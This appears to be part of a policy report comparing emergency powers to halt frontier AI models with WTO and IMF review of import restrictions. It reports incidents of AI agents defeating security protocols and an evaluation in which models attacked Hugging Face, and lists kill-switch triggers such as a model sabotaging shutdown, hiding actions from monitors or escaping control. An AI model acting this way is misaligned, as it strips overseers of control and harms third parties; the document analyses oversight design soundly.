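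Both arguments are much stronger for starting a restriction than for ending one. The July shutdown had to happen at once, but the largest run restarted more than five weeks later. The September pause lasted 11 days, which is long enough to show a few outside experts the test results and ask whether they would end it. The experts would still need the company's staff to explain the results, which is a good reason to have engineers in the room but not to leave the decision to their employer.

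The commercial objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. People who deal with such expense and delay every day, while rivals release new models, will tend to find the evidence for resuming a little more convincing than others would, and they also decide what the public sees and when.

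A company can also change its own rules. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. An earlier dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the safeguards for its next level of risk before it reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without fully defining those safeguards. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the policy in force at the release did define capability thresholds for the next level. According to Obsolete, those thresholds lacked the detailed warning tests of the original promise. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each revision, but the problem is that it was free to rewrite the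 promises that bound it.

However, these companies did stop, which was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI published some unflattering results afterwards. If an outside committee could prolong a voluntary pause, companies might be slower to declare one because they would no longer control when it ended. This is a serious worry, and it can't be tested against the cases so far because no company has yet had to pause on those terms.

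### The cases compared

| Restriction | Who imposed it | Evidence | Length | Who reviewed it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | Amazon's report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards | 12 to 30 June 2026; some Mythos 5 access from 26 June | The same department, including its testing centre | Withdrawal of the licence requirement after talks, a new filter and tests |
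| OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning on models for deployment | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems | Two weeks; exact dates not in the announcement | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision, after work on isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | The July incident and concern about more capable models | Until 28 August | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision, under its new safety and security requirements |
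| OpenAI's wider pause | OpenAI | A research model's limited access to the internet | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, with its own agents as attackers | OpenAI's decision, after repairs |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | General concern about security, alignment and self-improving AI; no specific breach | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic | Still in force when announced; depends on Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

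## Emergency powers over AI in law and in current proposals

In the 2026 cases, whoever stopped a model also decided when to restart it. A law could give those decisions to different people, and the European Union has partly done so. American officials can use export controls, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June, and a growing number of proposals would create powers designed for AI. Most of these laws and proposals describe how an order begins in much more detail than how it ends.

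### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, the products people use, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys off the shelves, police most systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. The steps and time limits below come from the Act as adopted in 2024, before later amendments.

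Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little in that time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

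The other states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company under Article 81 and decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified. If it was, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw its measure. For a system that breaks one of the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

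A body other than the authority that imposed the restriction therefore reviews it, by a deadline and without a court, but only once. The Commission considers whether the national authority was right, and the Act sets no later date by which anyone must check whether the danger remains. The default also favours the restriction, because a ban counts as justified if regulators in other countries stay silent, whether they agree with it or have nobody free to test the product.

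For general-purpose models, the process can start with a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 then lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the company reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

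None of these three articles limits how long an evaluation or a restriction may last. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation before it asks a company to reduce a systemic risk. For withdrawal, the harsher measure, Article 93 requires only that the Commission find the step necessary and appropriate. Perhaps the drafters assumed that an evaluation would always come first.

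The company has a right to be heard. The Act applies a rule from EU product law that gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an emergency the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action.

In the water-utility case, the Commission would probably be in charge, because one company makes both the model and the product. It would have good tools for finding out whether the new filter works, but no deadline for using them.

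### Three months under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits emergency measures by national regulators to three months. A company that operates across Europe normally answers to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets another national regulator act at once to protect people in its own country. That regulator must send its reasons without delay to the other regulators concerned, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, a standing body on which the national regulators sit. If it believes that a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which the board must make by simple majority within two weeks.

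Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. On 14 July its regulator, Datatilsynet, banned Meta from tracking the behaviour of Norwegian Facebook and Instagram users to target advertisements without their consent. The ban ran for three months from 4 August, with a fine of one million kroner for each day Meta did not comply. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban and lost in September. Datatilsynet then took the case to the board. On 27 October, about a week before the ban was due to expire, the board told the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, to impose a final ban across the European Economic Area.

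The time limit gave Datatilsynet a strong reason to persuade colleagues from other countries, who hadn't made the original decision and so didn't have to defend it. Those colleagues then extended the ban from one country to about thirty. A committee for AI restrictions could copy this arrangement fairly directly.

A committee reviewing a frontier model would have a harder job than the data protection board, because the facts it had to settle could be out of date by the time it voted. The board mostly had to decide whether Meta had a lawful basis for using people's data, a legal question whose answer does not change when an engineer trains a new filter. Article 66 protects only people's rights over their personal data, so it would be of little use against a model that helps attackers break into a water utility.

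### California's plan

California can't currently order a company to switch a model off. Its main law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers must report only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that included a kill switch, meaning a way to shut a model down in an emergency. In September 2026 he asked state agencies to reconsider the idea. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists among the reasons AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

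California's Government Operations Agency prepared the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the shutdown power alongside mandatory safety standards, continuous outside testing, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

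Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a model halted if there were an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately and stand during court review, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

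Companies could contest the state's ordinary corrective orders before they took effect. Only emergency orders would take effect before companies could contest them, so the definition of an emergency matters a great deal. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, which would make shutdown a last resort. If legislators adopt that condition, an official dealing with a cooperative company would have to rely on the company's own measures.

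The standard of evidence also needs careful drafting. UA.News uses the phrase "compelling evidence" of the threat, which may be more than anyone has on the first evening of an emergency. A law that required only a credible reason would let officials act on much less evidence, but would lead to more mistaken orders.

The rule for ending an order is right in principle because it ties the restriction to the danger, but somebody has to determine that the danger has passed. If legislators leave that to the official who signed the order, they'll repeat the main weakness of the June case. The emergency office's investigation could help if its findings arrived while the model was still off. A report published six months after the model came back would help only with future orders.

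The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the governor who signs or vetoes them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed emergency power before the U.S. Congress is in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

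The secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records. It would also have to tell its users and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

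An order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could start by limiting access, cutting computing power or disabling one capability. They would therefore have to consider whether an order is wider than necessary before issuing it. In June, the Commerce Department seems to have considered this only after issuing its order.

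The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a model kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

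This trigger is both too wide and too narrow. The last category requires no harm at all, and an agent that deletes the wrong files while tidying a folder might fit it. Yet the secretary can't act on a foreseeable danger until something has happened. The June order would probably have failed this test, since it followed a demonstration by researchers. In the water-utility case, the model did what its user asked, and the damage may have been far below $100 million. The secretary would have to argue that breaking into a utility was a goal the developer never intended, which is true but stretches the idea of lost control.

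Lieu and Moran also excluded anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. This is sensible because testers routinely provoke models into bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would test less. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the evaluation prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation".

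Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. One reason is that one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Anadolu Agency likewise treats the attack as a warning about what models could do, and such a warning would not necessarily have activated the bill's emergency power.

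The secretary might still argue that the exclusion covers only what happens inside the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has reached someone else's servers has clearly left one. The company's lawyers would reply that "other structured testing" carries no such condition, and they might win. The secretary could update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year by rule, but not the definition of an incident. Congress would do better to settle the question in the bill's text.

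A second gap may exclude new models. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before. The secretary could probably close this gap by rule.

The company may ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issue. The bill has no expiry date, no condition for lifting an order and no periodic review. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but doesn't have to say whether the danger remains.

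Suppose the company in the water-utility case had received such an order. It finished its filter after three weeks, so it would have missed the 48-hour window by nineteen days. It could still go to court, where the filter would count for little because it didn't exist when the secretary acted. It could also write to the secretary, who could ignore the letter. Lieu and Moran have provided a procedure for a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start, but none for a company that has since fixed the problem.

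As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

### Other proposals for Congress

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They proposed "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process for companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still consulting on the bill's text, so they could still add a procedure for ending an emergency order.

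In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. Blocking a model before release would at least avoid taking it away from people who already depend on it.

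A third measure, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Its original version would stop states from adding duties on audits and incident reports, two subjects on which California wants to go further. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since described a version that would keep state laws that are more protective.

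Anthropic has offered Congress a different approach in a draft bill it circulated in October. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a halt would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

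If Congress had passed the draft before June, the department would have had to convince a judge that a way of getting Fable 5 to find and exploit software flaws threatened damage on that scale. It would probably have lost, at least on the evidence it has made public. Whether that counts for or against the draft depends on one's view of the June order. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the recent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions in damage. Because the draft concerns risk, a judge could act before the damage occurs, so the lack of such incidents doesn't prove that the threshold is too high. But the government would have to forecast the damage from an attack that hasn't happened, which is difficult, and do so when it had the least information.

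Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November. Its main elements, according to Common Dreams (2026), include independent safety testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, meet safety thresholds before going further, and give outside evaluators "employee-like access". They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

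That waiting period has a fixed length, which most of these proposals lack, but it isn't really an emergency restriction, because nobody would have to find a danger for it to begin or find the model safe for it to end. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them, because the only federal bill it had supported, the October draft, included none of them.

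The most important criticism for review comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argued that scientists and regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous work an official endorsement. If they are right, a committee asked to lift a restriction would be just as unable to certify that a model had become safe.

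Any federal power also needs the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the order and an agreement with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Democrats won large majorities in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might attract enough support from both parties to reach those numbers, though he says this is less clear than for some other measures.

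### Acting before a court hearing

Anthropic's draft requires a judge to review an emergency order before it is issued, while the Kill Switch Act and California's plan leave judicial review until afterward. The objection to acting before review is based on the constitutional right to due process, which holds that the government shouldn't take away someone's property or business without letting them respond. Winning in court later won't repair the damage from a mistaken shutdown. Customers move to a competitor, and a hospital that built its records system around the model has to find another model within days. In June, a judge would at least have asked for the specifics that, according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's letter left out.

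The free-speech objection concerns prior restraints, orders that stop people from publishing before any court has found the publication unlawful. American courts are especially suspicious of them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law partly because it left the exhibitor to start the court case. It said the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. Anthropic's draft resembles the procedure the Court required, but under the Kill Switch Act the order stands until the company goes to court and wins.

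Unlike a film, a frontier model can break into a server as well as help people write and find things out, and a government may stop a break-in even if the attacker carried it out by typing text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but gave the government more room to regulate what the code does. On this reasoning, an order that blocks help with hacking would be much easier to defend than one that switches off the whole model, including its harmless uses. The free-speech objection therefore depends partly on how much an order blocks, and a narrow order would answer much of it even if no judge had reviewed the order first.

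The reply to both objections is that some harms can't be undone. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto warned of "potentially irreversible harms" from AI and said inaction could have extremely serious consequences, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A company can, at least in principle, claim compensation for an unlawful order, but a pathogen can't be recalled once it is released. American courts have long accepted this reasoning in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine before any hearing, because the owner could get a prompt one afterwards. The government had five days to respond to a request for temporary relief, the same period as in the Kill Switch Act.

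The comparison with mining is limited because an inspector who closes a mine can usually point to a physical hazard, such as an unstable slope above a road. An official who shuts down an AI model may have only one demonstration and a prediction about how people will use the model. This makes a mistake more likely and an early hearing more valuable.

Requiring a judge's approval first need not mean waiting for weeks, because courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. A delay of hours matters little if a model might help somebody build a weapon next month, but it matters much more if an agent is already moving through other companies' servers. In that situation, it would be odd to hold the government to a slower standard than OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets for its own staff. There is a good case for acting before a judge reviews the order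 in such an emergency, but it applies only to the first few hours or days and doesn't justify leaving the order unexamined for the following month.

### The powers compared

| Power | Status | Who orders | Trigger | Evidence required | Duration | Reviewer | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | Law (2024 text) | National authority | Danger to health, safety or rights, and too little correction by the company | Evaluation showing a breach of the Act | No fixed limit | Other member states and the Commission, once; courts | Authority withdraws it, or the Commission finds it unjustified |
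| AI Act, Articles 90, 92 and 93 | Law (2024 text) | Commission | Systemic risk or a breach of the Act | For mitigation of systemic risk, a serious and substantiated concern; for withdrawal, a finding that it is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | Commission; EU courts | Commission's decision |
| GDPR, Article 66 | Law | National data protection regulator | Urgent need to protect people's data rights | Regulator's stated reasons | At most three months | European Data Protection Board, on request; courts | Expiry or a final measure |
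| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Law | Commerce Department | National security concern | No explanation in the letter of why these two models needed it | "Until further notice" | The same department | Department withdrew the licence requirement |
| California shutdown order | Proposal | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Compelling evidence, in UA.News' account | Until the imminent danger passes | Court; the emergency office investigates afterwards | Officials rescind it, or a court suspends it |
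| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal (bill) | Homeland Security secretary | Covered incident outside testing | Secretary's finding that it occurred | No limit | Secretary, once; federal appeals court | No stated condition |
| Anthropic's October draft | Proposal | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Enough to persuade the judge | Presumably for the judge to set | Judge | Presumably by the judge's order |
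| Senate draft | Proposal | Federal government | Model judged unsafe before release | Awaiting bill text | Awaiting bill text | Federal court | Awaiting bill text |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Proposal | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Awaiting bill text | Awaiting bill text | Due process promised | Awaiting bill text |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Federal government | Model deemed unsafe | Independent tests | 60 to 90 days for the separate waiting period | Awaiting bill text | Awaiting bill text |

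These texts provide little regular review of orders by anyone other than a court. The GDPR comes closest, because its three-month limit applies whether or not anyone complains, and a standing board can take over the question. But the board acts only if a regulator asks, and it doesn't revisit its decision every few months. Under the AI Act, other countries and the Commission get one chance to object. The Kill Switch Act allows the company one request, made to the person who signed the order.

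These texts also differ in what happens to a restriction if nobody acts. A restriction under Article 66 ends, one under Article 79 is deemed justified, and one under the Kill Switch Act continues. Only Article 66 requires an official to make a case for keeping a restriction.

A proposed California ballot initiative would create something more like a standing committee. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *All Initiatives*, describes a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, delay some expansions of AI capability and certify independent evaluators. It would also review companies' plans for preventing harm and could issue, modify or revoke annual certifications. This regular review would cover the companies' plans rather than the emergency orders. To review its own orders as well, the commission would need some separation between the members who impose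 a restriction and those who review it.

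## How trade committees and the IMF reviewed import restrictions

A government that imposes an emergency trade restriction has long had to defend it before a committee of other governments. A country running short of foreign currency may temporarily limit its imports, and other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) then examine whether it still needs to. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies, advises them on how serious the shortage is. India kept import restrictions under these rules for about forty years, and the United States relied on the same rules for 150 days in 2026.

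### When a country may limit imports

A country's balance of payments records what it pays the rest of the world and what it receives. If exports, loans and investors bring in less than the country pays out, the central bank can cover the gap from its reserves, a stock of dollars, euros and other foreign assets. Once the reserves are gone, importers can't pay for fuel or medicine and the government may default on its foreign debts. Cutting public spending or building up exports can solve the problem slowly, while limiting imports can reduce the outflow within weeks.

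The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the WTO's rules, generally bans import quotas. Article XII makes an exception for a country that needs to protect its monetary reserves. According to the WTO's *Article XII Restrictions to Safeguard the Balance of Payments*, restrictions may not exceed what is necessary to stop a serious decline in reserves or prevent one that is imminent. A country whose reserves are already very low may also restrict imports to let them grow at a reasonable rate. Developing countries have an easier test under Article XVIII:B, where the threat need not be imminent and the reserves need only be inadequate.

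The same tests determine when a restriction must end. Under both articles, a country must relax its restrictions progressively as conditions improve, and eliminate them once conditions no longer justify them. This duty applies from the first day, whether or not anyone has complained. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such duty.

GATT also protects the restricting country. Reviewers may not tell it to lift a restriction on the ground that changing its employment or development policies would make the restriction unnecessary. This is fair, because a trade committee should not set a country's employment policy. But a government can nearly always say that critics of a restriction are really objecting to its policies, as India later did.

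### From notification to conclusion

Before 1958, GATT members set up a series of working parties to review these restrictions. In November 1958 they created a permanent Committee on Balance-of-Payments Restrictions, which any member may join. Most of its current deadlines and documents come from the WTO's *Understanding on the Balance-of-Payments Provisions*, which members agreed in 1994.

The country must notify the WTO's General Council, on which all members sit, no later than 30 days after it announces a significant new restriction. As far as possible, it must describe the measure by tariff line, the product categories that customs officers use. A country that doesn't notify can still face a review, because any member that suspects it of restricting imports for balance-of-payments reasons can bring the matter to the Committee. The chairman must then ask for information.

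Consultations have to begin within four months of the restriction's adoption. If the country doesn't ask for a meeting, the chairman invites it to one. Before the meeting, the country submits a paper describing the causes of the shortage, the restriction and its other efforts to restore its finances. The paper should also contain a plan for removing the restriction. A government therefore has to consider how its restriction will end while it is still justifying it, which the Commerce Department did not have to do in its June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

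The WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, prepares a separate factual background paper. The IMF gives a statement on the country's balance of payments and reserves. Members may send questions in advance and ask more at the meeting, where they can challenge the size of the restriction as well as the need for it. Under the 1994 rules, governments should prefer price-based measures, such as an import surcharge, to quotas. A government that chooses quotas must explain why a surcharge would not have been enough.

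The Committee then reports to the General Council. After a full consultation, its report should give conclusions and the facts and reasons behind them, and the Committee should try to propose recommendations. If the country has offered a timetable for removing its restrictions, the General Council may declare that keeping to the timetable counts as compliance. This gives governments an incentive to commit to dates. If members can't agree on any recommendation, the report records only their different views, and the restriction stays in place.

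GATT also provides a penalty. If members collectively find a serious breach that harms another country's trade, they can set a deadline for correcting it. If the restricting country misses the deadline, the members may release the harmed country from some of its own obligations, which usually lets it raise barriers in return.

Reviews continue for as long as the restriction does, normally every year for countries using Article XII and every two years for those using Article XVIII:B. Poorer countries, and developing countries that are removing restrictions on schedule, can use a simplified procedure, but only the least developed may use it more than twice in a row. *Balance of Payments*, a summary by the office of the US Trade Representative, adds that a member can also request a full consultation because the restricting country's finances have improved. The company in the water-utility case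 needs a similar right to request a review because of its new filter.

A note attached to Article XII requires the "utmost secrecy" in these consultations, for good reason. A rumour that a country was about to limit imports could make traders rush to buy foreign goods, and public discussion of its falling reserves could reduce them further. An AI committee would have similar reasons to withhold the details of an unrepaired weakness, but it could still publish its decision and most of its reasoning.

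### How far the IMF's findings bind members

Roughly, the IMF finds the facts about reserves and the Committee judges the restriction, but the IMF also makes some judgements about the reserves. Under Article XV:2 of GATT, members must consult the IMF on balance-of-payments questions and accept its statistical and other factual findings. In reaching a final decision, they must also accept the IMF's view of what counts as a serious decline in reserves, a very low level of reserves or a reasonable rate of increase.

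Under GATT, the IMF both reports the facts about a country's monetary reserves and judges whether they are very low or in serious decline. The Committee still decides whether a restriction goes further than the shortage requires, whether a less damaging measure would do, and how quickly the country should remove it. Article XV:2 also extends the IMF's role to the "financial aspects" of other matters under discussion, but it is hard to tell how much that phrase includes.

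The WTO's *Report on the Consultations with India* (1997) records an argument among members about those limits. India said that governments were the best judges of whether their own reserves were adequate. The European Union's delegate responded by reading Article XV:2 aloud, and Canada said the IMF was the body legally responsible for the determination. Brazil's delegate accepted that the IMF had an important role, but said that a balance-of-payments situation came in shades of grey and that no single statistic or opinion should decide it.

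The text supports the European and Canadian view on the level of reserves, since "shall accept" leaves little room for another reading. Brazil's argument was stronger on the other matters the Committee had to weigh. A gap in the wording could also help a developing country. Article XV:2 mentions a "very low" level of reserves, the phrase used in Article XII, while the test in Article XVIII:B is only whether reserves are inadequate, which they can be well before they are very low.

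A more serious weakness is that the obligation to accept the IMF's findings limits what members may say in a decision but doesn't force them to reach one.

### India's import quotas

India had consulted regularly with GATT members about its restrictions since 1957. In November 1994 the Committee praised its economic reforms, and India said it hoped to require import licences only for environmental and safety reasons by 1996–97, if its finances kept improving. When full consultations opened in December 1995, almost a third of its tariff lines were still subject to quantitative restrictions, which limit how much can be imported. The IMF thought India could remove these within about two years.

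In January 1997 the IMF told the Committee that India's reserves were not inadequate and faced no threat of serious decline. The Committee then invited India to propose a timetable for removing its restrictions, which shows that the two articles did not end restrictions automatically after such a finding. In May India notified restrictions on 2,714 tariff lines and offered to remove them in three stages by the end of March 2006.

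Most of the richer members thought nine years was absurd for a country without a balance-of-payments problem. The European Union, Canada and Norway had wanted two years, while Egypt, Sri Lanka and others supported India's plan. India came down to seven years, and the European Union eventually went up to five, on condition that India stopped relying on Article XVIII:B. India's delegate said his reaction to five was the same as Australia's reaction to seven. On 1 July the chairman closed the meeting and had everyone's views recorded. Because the Committee worked by consensus, the two-year gap left all the remaining restrictions in place.

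By then the restrictions also served other purposes. India's delegate warned that a surge in imports could cost 180 million workers who depended on farming and 40 million textile workers their livelihoods. Australia's delegate replied that India was delaying the removal of restrictions on farm products to protect farmers, and that this had nothing to do with reserves. India was right to worry about its farmers, but Article XVIII:B didn't permit restrictions for that purpose. Over forty years, whole industries had grown under the protection of the quotas, and each would have lost something if the government had admitted the emergency was over.

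#### The panel's questions

Two weeks after the deadlock, the United States began a formal dispute. The 1994 Understanding let members use the WTO's dispute procedure as well as the Committee. A three-person panel heard the case, and its findings are in the WTO's *India* (1999).

The panel asked the IMF whether India's reserves were inadequate on 18 November 1997, the day the panel was established, and whether they were in serious decline or threatened with one. It also asked what level would have been inadequate and what would have counted as a serious decline. Answering such questions commits an adviser to a standard that others can examine and apply again later.

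The IMF replied that India had $25.1 billion in reserves, enough to pay for about six months of imports and $5.6 billion more than a year earlier. It estimated that India's short-term debts and the foreign investment that could leave quickly totaled $16 billion, and said that reserves significantly below that amount could be considered inadequate. The IMF acknowledged that such assessments involve "a considerable degree of subjective judgment".

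India seized on this admission and proposed four other tests:

- Six months of imports required $22 billion.
- Three months of imports, half of the country's debt payments and an allowance for delays in trade payments required a little more than $22 billion.
- A rule that short-term debt and foreign portfolio investment should not exceed 60% of reserves required more than $27 billion.
- A rule comparing foreign assets with the currency in circulation gave a minimum of $16 billion and a desirable level of $28 billion.

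India therefore passed two of its own tests and was well above the minimum in another. It failed only the 60% rule, by less than a tenth, and never explained why that rule was better than the others. Its central bank had also called reserves comfortable "by any criteria" in its annual report. The panel found that the reserves were adequate and were neither in serious decline nor threatened with it.

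The panel took Article XV:2 into account and could have treated the IMF's answer as final under it, but it also worked through India's alternatives and compared the IMF's view with that of India's own central bank. This made it much harder for India to argue that an outside body had dictated the outcome.

#### How likely the danger must be to return

India also made an argument that would appeal to an AI ministry. Under a note to Article XVIII, a country need not remove its restrictions if doing so would "thereupon" bring back the conditions that justified them. India predicted that imports would surge, and estimated that free entry for the restricted goods could have added $30.6 billion to an annual import bill of $43.5 billion.

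The panel read "thereupon" as "immediately", though it accepted that this could mean longer than a few days or weeks. India had to point to clearly identified circumstances, because someone can almost always argue that things might someday get worse. India had also forecast imports when it needed to forecast reserves. A surge in imports doesn't by itself deplete reserves, since foreign investment may rise as well, and India had said little about investment.

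This is a sensible way to stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent. It was also fairly safe for India, which could have restricted imports again if its reserves had collapsed. If a model runs on a company's servers, a government can likewise switch it off again. But once the company has published the model's weights, anyone can copy them and the government can't take them back, so a committee would have good reason to accept a less certain danger as grounds for delay.

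The choice of date also mattered. By June 1998, the Asian financial crisis had spread and India was under economic sanctions for testing nuclear weapons. The panel judged the restrictions as of November 1997 and declined to count events that nobody had foreseen then. It did check reserves for the months in between, but they had moved only between $23.9 billion and $26.2 billion, so it saw no reason to change its conclusion. A committee reviewing an AI restriction will often face the same problem, because a model or its safeguards can change during the hearing.

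#### The appeal and the end of the quotas

The panel reported in April 1999, and India appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal. The Appellate Body's report, also titled *India* (1999), lists five grounds of appeal. India argued that the panel had no right to judge balance-of-payments measures, had misread two provisions, had mishandled the burden of proof and had not made an objective assessment. On 23 August the Appellate Body upheld the panel's findings. It saw no sign that the panel had left the decision to the IMF, because the panel had examined the IMF's views critically and considered other evidence.

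India removed its last balance-of-payments quotas in April 2001. It could have kept some of them until 2002 under the five-year compromise it had refused. The other side didn't do especially well either, since it had asked for two years and waited almost four.

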